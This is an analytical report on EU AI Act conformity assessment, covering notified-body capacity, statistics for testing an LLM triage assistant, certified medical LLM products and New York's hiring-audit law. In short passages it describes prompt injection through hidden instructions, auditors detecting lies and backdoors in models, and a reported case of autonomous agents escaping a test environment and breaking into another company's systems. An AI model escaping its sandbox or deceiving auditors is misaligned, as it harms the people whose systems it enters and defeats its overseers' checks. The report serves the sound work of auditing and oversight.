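A body has this interim power only if, when it was notified under the product law, the authority checked that it met four of the AI Act's requirements: independence from the provider, compliance with the ban on consultancy, professional competence, and enough staff at all times who know the relevant kinds of AI. An authority that approved a device assessor in 2020 probably did not ask about language models. On a strict reading, that assessor has no interim power until someone checks, so the 53 device bodies do not all qualify automatically.

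Bodies that hold the interim power must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. Article 43(3) sets no end date for the power, but the European Union describes it in recital 18 of the amending regulation as a power "for 18 months from 27 July 2026". It would then end on 27 January 2028, one day before the application deadline.

The difference matters to a body that applies on time and is still waiting for a decision that spring. It can carry on assessing under the wording of the article, but under the wording of the recital it must stop, and its clients have to wait or move to a designated body, if there is one.

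The article should prevail, because EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but don't let them override it. Following the recital would also be odd, because the power to check the AI Act's requirements for products would expire six months before those requirements apply on 2 August 2028.

There is a case for an end date, though, because without one a weak body could apply on the last day, send incomplete papers and keep certifying AI products until the authority refused it. A manufacturer that doesn't want to rely on a legal argument should ask its assessor when it plans to apply, and prefer one that will apply well before the deadline. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing its own interpretation.

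### Counting back from the deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended Act enters into force |
| Early 2027 | Earliest start of designation procedures, in Team-NB's estimate |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI requirements it will limit for products |
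| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the Annex III uses, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing bodies to apply for designation |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in products |

Most device assessors take 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate. To get a certificate covering the AI requirements by 2 August 2028, the triage company would have to sign between February and July 2027. If Team-NB is right about early 2027, few device assessors will have a designation by then, so the company would have to rely on one with the interim power.

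If the company insists on a designated body, and its chosen body applies on the last permitted day, a certificate would follow between late February and late July 2029, even if the authority approved the body immediately. That is about seven to twelve months after the rules start.

The Commission's new time limits for device assessments don't make this plan workable. The longest path takes 170 days without pauses. There are 187 days between 28 January and 2 August 2028, which leaves 17 for the designation. Other member states have at least 14 of those days to object, so the authority would have at most three days to examine the candidate.

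Bodies that apply in 2027 would leave far more room. The 13 to 18 months is for new certificates. A tool that already has an MDR certificate would need an additional check of the AI requirements, which should be quicker.

The exemption for products already on sale could cause a queue for assessors, because a company that wants to use it has to finish its ordinary device assessment before August 2028. Manufacturers still moving from the old device laws to the MDR will want the same assessors at about the same time.

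Biometric systems have the tighter schedule. Their rules start on 2 December 2027, and the interim power doesn't help because it covers only AI in products. If assessments took as long as those of medical devices, suppliers would have needed contracts between June and November 2026, before most countries had a working notifying authority. These assessments may well be shorter, since they involve no clinical evaluation. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027 and no body holds the right code, a new supplier of face recognition for shopping centres will have no lawful way to launch, while established competitors could keep selling their existing systems.

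### Late standards

The harmonised standards were still delayed in July 2026. Without them, more biometric suppliers and toymakers need an assessor, and Team-NB expects each assessment to be more complex.

The July 2026 amendments also add to the standards organisations' work, because the Commission must ask them for further documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These documents have to build on the AI Act standards, so they are unlikely to be finished before those standards are.

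An assessor that wants to train its staff in early 2027 will be teaching them rules that are still changing. The Commission is due to list which requirements it will limit for products, which could spare device assessors much duplicated work, but the list isn't due until August 2027, a year before the rules apply.

### Warnings from the assessors

In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (April 2025), Team-NB called the timelines tight and welcomed talks on coordinating designation between countries. RAPS reported that by October it was telling the Commission that too few assessors could "massively hinder" the Act and delay new products. After the May 2026 deal, Team-NB complained that legislators had let almost two years pass without setting up designation procedures. It predicted bottlenecks and said that, under current policies, implementation would fail for medical devices.

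Its members have a financial interest in this. Designation costs them money, and they wanted to avoid going through it twice. They also asked for less detailed rules on staff qualifications, which would make hiring cheaper, and for reimbursement of their rising costs. A joint submission with the notified bodies' coordination group, summarised in IPN's *TEAM-NB & NBCG-Med*, asked the Commission to strengthen the "sustainability" of the notified body system, which presumably includes its finances.

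The warning is still credible because the AI Act has so far followed the same course as the MDR, including the first postponement. The association's dates are also easy to check against the law. Its claim that the qualification rules are excessive deserves more suspicion, since those rules are among the few safeguards against incompetent assessors.

The delay may be a poor measure of how many capable assessors exist. Before the Omnibus passed, an industry commentator told Medical Device Network that the hold-up was due less to a lack of notified bodies than to the unfinished process for designating them. If so, the number of designated bodies could rise quickly once authorities start work. The harder question would then be how many people at those bodies understand AI.

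### Competition for specialists

The AI Act requires notified bodies to employ people with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. Notifying authorities need the same people to examine the assessors, market surveillance authorities need them to check products already on sale, and AI companies are hiring them too. TÜV-Verband wants Germany to build up its market surveillance quickly, which would make the state compete with the association's own members for staff.

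The European Commission has itself struggled to find AI expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest model makers, has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit and is still building the technical knowledge it needs. If the AI Office has so few, a medium-sized certifier will probably find it hard to hire even two or three AI safety specialists.

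Device assessors could retrain some of their own staff. Team-NB says training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so someone who starts in January 2027 would be ready between January and July 2028, just in time. An experienced software reviewer might need less time. But assessment bodies cut staff in 2025, and their managers will want to see orders before hiring again.

Those orders are uncertain. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) warned that the pending reform of the MDR could remove medical devices from the AI Act altogether. Assessment bodies therefore have to decide whether to hire AI specialists now without knowing whether most of their expected clients will need them in 2028.

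### How many assessors does Europe need?

Fairly few of the AI systems in use need a third-party assessor, because providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses. Demand for assessors comes from biometric suppliers and makers of regulated products, mostly medical devices.

Suppose 1,000 AI devices of all kinds needed a check against the AI Act in a single year. That guess is meant to be high, since the radiology register had only 173 products in 2023. The 53 device bodies would then average about 19 checks each. The number of MDR certificates rose by about 5,800 in the year to February 2026, so roughly one certificate in six would come with an AI check, and the assessor would be reading most of those files anyway.

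On these numbers, Europe would need a few competent people at each of perhaps twenty or thirty bodies before August 2028, not hundreds of new AI assessors. The averages could hide a serious shortage in narrow fields. If only three bodies could judge a language model that talks to patients, the triage company would have to queue at one of them while other bodies had free staff.

Assessing each product may also take more effort than a reviewer of ordinary software expects. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have dropped the rule that gives assessors of AI in products access to a provider's data for testing. BSI (2026) devoted a section of its recommendations to the removal of dataset testing, and lawmakers kept the rule. Keeping it is good for safety, but notified bodies need staff who know how to use the data.

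### Assessors that use AI

Assessors may get through more work by using AI themselves. According to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, experts at a RAPS conference in Barcelona discussed how notified bodies and manufacturers already use it. Another panel there urged regulatory staff to learn more about AI but cautioned them against relying on it too much, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*.

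Language models could save assessors a lot of time. Device assessors say that many files arrive incomplete, and a model can check a file against a list of required contents in minutes. It can also look for contradictions, such as a risk that appears in the risk analysis but not in the test plan. For an AI product, it could help write new test cases and score thousands of answers, which a notified body would otherwise need clinicians to do. Halving the reading time would increase capacity for that part of the work as much as doubling the number of reviewers, and a notified body could start using such a tool long before it could train new reviewers.

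Manufacturers have the same tools as assessors, so their files should arrive more complete, and probably also longer and in greater numbers. Assessors will spend some of the time they save reading them.

A more serious problem arises if the triage company drafts its risk analysis with a language model and the assessor checks it with the same model or a similar one, because the check is likely to miss some of the same things as the draft. If the company's model left severe asthma out of the test cases, the assessor's model might not catch the omission. An assessor can reduce this risk by having a clinician list the dangerous conditions before any person or model reads the company's file.

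## Can an outside assessor verify that a foundation model was integrated safely?

An assessor can't check whether the triage assistant is "safe" until the company says what it counts as a failure and how many failures it would accept. For example, an assessor could check the claim that version 4 of the assistant, when used in German by adults who contact this clinic, tells fewer than 1 in 100 patients with an emergency to stay at home or wait.

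The claim is limited to one version because another language model may behave differently, and to one clinic because patients, languages and nurses vary. The company has to propose the figure of 1 in 100 because neither the AI Act nor the MDR sets one, and the assessor has to decide whether it is good enough. The company also needs to make a claim about false alarms, because an assistant that sent every caller to the emergency department would never miss an emergency but would be unusable.

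### What the assessor would examine

The assessor would first have to decide what counts as part of the system. The triage system consists of the language model, the company's instructions, the database of medical sources as of a certain date, the chat window and the nurse who takes over worrying cases. The company doesn't control all of these. For example, the model's maker may run a safety filter in front of the model and could change that filter without changing the model's version number. If the company's file covers only the software its own developers wrote, it leaves out the model that produces the answers.

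Listing the hazards takes knowledge of language models as well as medicine. A clinician would think of severe asthma, while someone who knows language models would think of invented facts and of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model reads. TU Dresden, a German university, gives the example of a hidden instruction that makes a model overlook a visible tumour in a tissue sample. Patients have little reason to attack an assistant they are asking for help, but the assistant also reads its database, so the assessor should find out who can edit it.

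The nurse is a weaker safeguard than she appears, because in the company's design the assistant decides which cases are worrying and passes only those to her. She never sees a patient with severe asthma whom the assistant judges to be fine, so she can't catch any of the emergencies it fails to recognise. An assessor could spot this flaw from a flow chart, without running any tests. If the nurse also read one in ten of the replies that told a patient to stay at home, she could catch at most a tenth of the missed emergencies, and the company would learn roughly how common they are.

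How much anyone can find out after an accident depends on the logs. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another firm's model typically holds the logs, the prompts, the documents the software searches and a record of the model's tool calls, but not the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company can still reconstruct a conversation from this material, provided it recorded which version of the model answered, which passages the software retrieved and what the nurse did.

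The monitoring plan should state how the company will find out what happened to patients the assistant told to stay home, and how many missed cases would lead the company to switch the assistant off. Reviewing complaints alone would overlook patients who went to a hospital elsewhere and never complained.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the company tests the assistant on n emergencies and it gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor can work out how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, usually with a cut-off of 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

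p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

| Failure rate the company wants to rule out | Clean tests needed | Physicians' time to judge the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

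The last column gives the hours needed if three physicians each spend ten minutes judging the urgency of each case. A ten-person company could probably pay for 150 hours, but 15,000 hours is about nine years of full-time work for one physician.

These numbers assume no misses. With one miss, the company needs about 470 tests to support the same 1 in 100 claim, and with two misses about 630. A system that meets the claim can also fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed rate, would get through 300 tests without a miss only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. A company that can run only 300 tests therefore needs an assistant much better than its claim to be likely to pass.

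The claim concerns patients with emergencies, who may be rare. If one conversation in 50 were an emergency, the company would have to go through about 15,000 ordinary conversations to find 300 emergencies, so it will deliberately collect or write them instead. Testing on emergencies can also reduce the number of tests needed to support an ambitious claim. On the same assumption, "fewer than 1 missed emergency in 10,000 conversations" means fewer than 1 miss in 200 emergencies, which 600 emergency tests with no misses would support.

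Independent test results are harder to get than they seem. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool missed no emergencies in 128 responses to textbook cases, which by the formula would put its failure rate below 2.3%. But the responses covered only four emergencies, with the wording and the patient varied. If a model that recognises a stroke once tends to recognise it every time, the effective sample size is closer to four, and the bound for n = 4 is 53%. An assessor should count the different medical situations in a test set before counting the responses.

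A test with no failures across all patients is also weak evidence about any one group. If 20 of the 300 cases involve asthma and the assistant gets them all right, its failure rate on asthma could still be about 14%.

The assessor also needs to know how many times the company ran the tests. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the company ran 20 such sets, it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and it could submit only that one. A less dishonest company might fix each failure and rerun the same 300 cases until they all passed, which shows only that it fixed those cases. The assessor can easily guard against this by keeping back some cases that the company has never seen.

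### When the tests don't resemble the patients

The formula holds only if the test cases are like the cases the assistant will handle. Suppose 300 tests without a failure represent 95% of real emergencies, and the other 5% are unlike anything in the test set, perhaps because the patient is drunk or a daughter is writing for her father. The tests put no limit on the failure rate in that 5%, so in the worst case the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Even 30,000 tests of the same kind would only bring it down to about 5%.

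In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used the models did far worse than the models had done alone on written descriptions. An assessor who relies only on clinicians' written cases is therefore verifying how the model performs on those cases, which may be much better than how people perform when they use it.

Article 42 of the AI Act offers some encouragement to use more representative data. Authorities presume that a system meets the relevant rule on representative data if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use. For the triage company, such data could include real messages from the clinic's patients, used with their consent. But the company didn't train the model, so it could meet only the testing half of the condition, and it is unclear whether that would be enough for the presumption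 to apply.

Even a good set of local cases covers only one place, but the company can sell a certified device throughout the EU. A clinic in a town with many recent immigrants, or one where the nurse works only in the mornings, would have to repeat part of the test itself to know whether the claim holds there.

### What can the assessor get access to?

Annex VII of the AI Act, in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, lets notified bodies do more than review documents. Where relevant to the assessment, they get full access to the provider's training, validation and testing data sets, including remotely. They can require more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out adequate ones themselves, "as appropriate". They may examine the trained model and its parameters only after giving reasons, showing that they need the access to assess conformity,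 and exhausting all other reasonable means. Article 43 extends these powers to AI in medical devices.

Annex VII gives an assessor strong powers when the company under assessment trained its own model. The triage company, however, can hand over only its test cases, database and instructions, because the training data and parameters belong to the model's maker. Annex VII doesn't specify who has to grant access to these, and the maker has not applied for an assessment. The written agreement that Article 25 requires between supplier and provider might oblige the maker to give an assessor access, though the maker could argue that trade secrets prevent it.

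Article 53 also shows how little thought lawmakers gave to this case. It requires the maker of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model and what the results were, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national competent authority on request. A notified body is neither, so it has no direct right to the documentation, including the results of the maker's own tests. A market surveillance authority that assesses a face-recognition system for the police does have that right, because it counts as a national competent authority.

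If the assessor concludes that the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The triage company can't retrain somebody else's model, so it would have to find a different one.

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access to a model. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access has the model itself. Grey-box access lies between them, but its definition varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it as a partial view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to words, and the ability to fine-tune it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses the term for the position of a firm that deploys somebody else's model. The triage company holds logs and prompts but sees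 almost nothing inside the model, so it has grey-box access under the second definition and little more than black-box access under the first. Anyone who promises an assessor grey-box access should specify what that includes.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each kind of access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' size, how far into a model they could see and how many queries they could make. The value of access differed a lot across the three auditing tasks.

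In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor network was reasonably large, while seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers' explanation is that the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. The rate of missed emergencies is also an average of outputs. To measure it, an assessor needs good cases and many queries, which remote access allows.

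In another task, a dishonest developer passed off a classifier's answer to a different input as the real one. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. When they could see all the internal layers, their average score rose to roughly 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The closest parallel for the triage assistant would be a company, or its supplier, showing the assessor a better model than the one patients get. An assessor who saw only a language model's outputs would probably do better than the auditors who saw only the classifier's, because a paragraph of text contains more information than a yes or no.

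The remaining task was detecting lies told by four language models. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view inside the model, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and the internal layer. But they had trained only on lies that the model was instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, the score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, more access made detection worse. White-box access seems to help most with failures that the auditor already knows to look for.

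*Expanding External Access* also notes that black-box methods, which rely on a model's outputs, have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (ways round a model's refusals) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). A triage company can't rule out a backdoor in its supplier's model by sending it asthma cases. Whoever audits the model's maker should look for these problems, because a notified body that did so for every small customer would be repeating the same investigation with worse tools.

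Even auditors of the model developers often get little access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access to the most advanced systems is often limited to a black-box connection and dependent on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An assessor acting for a ten-person customer would have much less leverage than those researchers.

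The assessor can see how the model behaves in one particular product, which the model's maker usually cannot. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that no single actor can see all of a complex AI system, because internal teams have the deepest technical access while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the version that the company tested. Many suppliers let a customer pin a version, so that the customer keeps getting the same dated model instead of the newest one. Pinning is the easiest way for the triage company to keep its evidence valid, and an assessor should require it. Pinning works only until the supplier retires the version, and it doesn't stop the supplier from changing the systems it runs around the model.

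For biometric systems, Annex VII requires the provider to tell the notified body before any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. The rule does not cover AI in medical devices, whose manufacturers follow the MDR's own procedure for approving changes.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system goes on learning after sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications when the provider set them out in advance in the technical documentation. Replacing one model with another isn't learning, so this exception doesn't cover it. The triage company has a better argument under the Act's general definition, which treats a change as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the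 first assessment.

The company could therefore include a plan for replacing the model in its original file. It might promise to use only models from the same maker, to rerun its 600 emergencies along with 100 new ones that the assessor holds, and not to switch if the new model misses more than one. The assessor would approve this plan once. It is far from certain that authorities would accept a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet, and the company would still need to satisfy the MDR's separate rules on changes.

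American law already has a procedure for approving some changes to a medical device in advance. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan set by their doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five categories of change that the company may make later, including new insulin products, new languages and new ways of entering data. Each change must pass all of a set of automated tests and leave the dosing logic unchanged. According to the FDA's clearance letter, changes consistent with this change plan need no new notification. None of the five categories mentions replacing the language model that talks to patients, although that is the change a small company is most likely to be forced to make.

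Public measurements of how much a certified product's behaviour changes between versions are scarce, partly because outsiders often can't tell when a version has changed. Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, warn that users of Prof. Valmed, the certified tool for doctors, might not notice a software update. They did measure how much its answers varied without an update, by asking the same version 130 neurology questions four times each. For 17 of the questions, the four answers didn't all get the same rating.

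This variation makes changes between versions hard to detect. If two versions each answered a different set of 130 questions and got about three-quarters right, their scores would have to differ by around ten percentage points before an assessor could rule out chance. Giving both versions the same questions can reveal smaller differences. It is also cheap for a triage company, which has to pay physicians only once to judge how urgent each case is, because their judgement doesn't depend on the model. The company can then run each new version on the same cases and have a doctor review only those where the advice has changed.

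### A certified product: Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed is the best-documented case of a small company building a product on a language model and having a notified body assess it.

| | |
|---|---|
| Maker | Start-up based in Langen, Germany |
| Purpose | Answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment, with references |
| Risk class | IIb under the MDR, announced in April 2025 |
| Assessor | A notified body that VDE did not name in its announcement |
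| Language model | Undisclosed, though public sources point to GPT-4 |
| Sources it searches | More than 2.5 million documents, according to the company |
| Published results of the certification tests | None when Kirschner and colleagues wrote |

The strictest limits are on who may use the tool and how. iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark* quotes the instructions for use. iatroX sells a competing product, but anyone can look up the instructions. Users need medical training, must not base a decision on the tool alone, and should know that it draws on a limited set of guidelines that may not apply in their country. The terms of use add that the answers may contain errors and are not medical advice. These limits put a trained person between the language model and the patient in every case, whereas the triage company's nurse sees only some cases.

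Kirschner and colleagues, neurologists in Düsseldorf with no ties to the company, tested the tool in June 2025 on 130 questions derived from American neurology guidelines. They rated 76.2% of the answers correct, 14.6% inaccurate and 6.9% wrong, a category that includes potentially dangerous information. The tool declined to answer the remaining three questions (2.3%), all about diagnosing brain death. With nine wrong answers in 130, the true rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be as high as about 12%.

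The team had already put the same questions to 16 other models or configurations. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of them, none of which retrieved documents or restricted its search to selected websites. One model, which had built-in reasoning and searched only two neurology websites, did significantly better than Prof. Valmed. The certified product was therefore about as good as the ordinary commercial tools of its day. The neurologists suggest that certification may make it harder to move to newer kinds of model, which would leave a certified product's accuracy unchanged while uncertified products improve.

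The test has weaknesses. The questions and sample answers were already public, so the model may have seen them in training. European doctors don't always follow American guidelines. The test also didn't measure whether doctors would notice an inaccurate answer, and they may well do so when they read it next to its references.

Two smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. Kirschner and colleagues cite a rheumatology study in which Prof. Valmed was slightly worse at diagnosis than GPT-5 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?* compared Prof. Valmed with GPT-4o and a custom tool on questions about multiple sclerosis. Prof. Valmed scored slightly higher than both, but the difference was not statistically significant.

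The product's uses have also expanded. In August 2026, T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026) announced that Prof. Valmed could work inside hospital software and take account of a patient's age, medical history and records. Under the terms that iatroX described earlier that year, the tool gave no patient-specific recommendations. The notified body may have approved the wider use later, or the original certification may have covered it, but a hospital can't tell which from the announcement.

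The certificate shows that a start-up can get a language-model product through a class IIb assessment, with help from VDE's consultants and testing centre, and that a notified body was willing to judge one. It means that the maker has a quality management system, must report serious incidents and must undergo an outside audit every year. A hospital can't learn from it how often the tool is wrong, and the best public estimate of that comes from neurologists who used a free trial of the tool.

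A certificate could contain more. For biometric systems, Annex VII requires it to include all the information relevant to evaluating the system's conformity, and the provider has to put a copy in the EU database. Lawmakers left that Annex VII paragraph out of the rules for AI in products. If they had included it, doctors might have been able to read how many answers the notified body had seen and how many were wrong.

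The FDA publishes more, but its six-page summary on UpDoc never mentions a language model. The FDA required no clinical study and relied on software tests and a study of whether patients and doctors could use the app safely. The summary gives no results from either. According to a review cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, 24% of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024 had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials.

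### Narrow tools and open conversations

The case that an outside assessor can verify safe integration rests on narrow products like UpDoc, which its company describes as the first FDA-cleared medical software in which patients talk to a language model. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. An assessor can test that algorithm almost exhaustively because the same inputs always give the same dose. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* reports another narrow product, a medical coding assistant that the company counts as the second language-model product certified in class II.

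The triage company could copy this design. The language model would turn a patient's description into answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the inhaler still works, and a table written by doctors would turn the answers into advice. The assessor could check every row of the table. The remaining tests would cover whether the model records the answers correctly. This is a narrower task than judging urgency, and mistakes in it are easier to see in the logs.

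Monitoring can then supply evidence that would be too expensive for any company to collect before launch. A service with 100 conversations a day reaches 30,000 in 300 days. If one in 50 is an emergency, the service will see 600 emergencies, enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 200. But it is hard to find out what happened to those patients. If the clinic learned the outcome for only 360 of the 600 and found no misses, the true number of misses could be anywhere from 0 to 240, and the patients it lost track of may include those who did worst. Phoning a random sample of the patients whom the assistant told to stay at home would give a better estimate than waiting for patients to report back.

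The sceptics start with the first step of the MDR procedure, in which a manufacturer defines what the product is for. The manufacturer then estimates the risks of that use, reduces them and monitors what remains. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that general-purpose models are hard to fit into this order. The company can write "triage" in the instructions, but patients can type anything, and a general-purpose model will usually answer. Someone who asks about a cough may go on to ask how much paracetamol is too much.

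Jacobs and colleagues add that a one-off examination of a black-box or learning system is inconclusive. They want assessors to examine how the provider deals with unforeseen behaviour and to keep checking while the system is in use. The July 2026 amendments moved towards this for AI in products by requiring both an examination of the system and an audit of the provider's quality management. Most uses listed in Annex III have no such requirement. For example, a firm that scores job applicants checks its own quality management once, and no outside auditor checks whether the firm continues to follow it.

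Both sides could accept the same triage assistant with a fixed question list, a pinned model and phone calls to a sample of patients. They disagree about agents. Suppose the assistant also books the appointment, cancels the patient's old one and messages the family doctor, and a typical case takes ten such steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 10% of cases will contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes would be harmless, but an assessor would have to work out which, and the number of possible sequences grows much faster than anyone can write test cases. With present methods, an assessor could reasonably certify the assistant that only gives advice and refuse the one that also acts on it, unless a person confirms each step that could hurt the patient.

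## What else could supply the missing capacity?

Under the AI Act, providers of most hiring, credit and education tools will assess their own products, so employers and banks can't count on an outsider having checked the tools they buy. New York City instead puts the duty on employers, and since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has barred them from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits contain less information than they appear to.

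### New York's hiring audits

The auditor compares how often the tool advances applicants of each sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 would comply by publishing the figure and telling applicants about the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

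For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers in the months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but some of it may not score applicants, so the 2% isn't a compliance rate.

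Outsiders can't calculate one. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool didn't count. The employer who pastes 80 CVs into a chatbot could say, perhaps truthfully, that its own impression of the candidates mattered more than the ranking.

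Employers also have a reason to avoid an audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win.

Employers had little chance of being fined. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, received two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to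 the employer.

On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, DCWP invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit. But rejected applicants rarely know which software the employer used, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 had published an audit, so they were probably among the more conscientious employers. The review did not cover the many employers that had published nothing.

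The department's then commissioner, Mayuga (2025), had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. After the Comptroller's audit, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints or to research why there were so few complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells these audits and would benefit from tougher enforcement, so their report that the department refused these steps is credible.

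Enforcement may be improving. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner with a background in federal consumer protection. But his investigators would still have to prove how much weight an employer gave to a score.

### What the audits measured

Better compliance would have produced more audits like the existing ones, and in 83% of those the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. The women's ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53 if all 50 were women the tool rejected, and rise to 1.2 if all 50 were women it advanced. Using limits of this kind, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8. On a milder assumption about the applicants with missing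 data, the share was 28%.

The rules also let auditors pool data from many employers that use the same tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance ignores the difference between a pooled ratio and the ratio for a single position. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women for one job, and the reverse for another, with equal numbers of applicants. The pooled ratio is 1.0, while the ratio for each job is 0.6.

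About 16% of the audit reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. This is possible because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see how the vendor trained the tools.

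The AI Act avoids one of New York's mistakes by requiring providers who decide that a listed system isn't high-risk to enter it in an EU database, so authorities can see who opted out. The European Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in November 2025, but lawmakers kept it and shortened the entry. The database won't help with the many small employers who never realise the Act applies to them.

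### Other sources of capacity

The table compares the alternatives on each of the five parts of safety capacity. Like those in the earlier table on small firms, its entries are judgements based on the evidence, not measurements.

| | Knowing the risks | Testing | Information from the maker | Power to change the system | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More work by the model's maker | General failures | The model, not the product | The main gain | Longer notice, stable versions | Little |
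| Voluntary certification | Checks that the firm has a process | Very little | None | None | Checks that a plan exists |
| Regulatory sandbox | Advice from the regulator | A supervised trial | Little | None | Only during the trial |
| Shared testing facility | Specialists and test cases | The main gain | None | None | None afterwards |
| Public regulator | Advice before the application | Checks the firm's tests | Only if the law lets it demand them | Can order changes or a recall | Incident reports |
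| Licensed private verifier | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Can withdraw its approval | Repeat checks, if the licence requires them |

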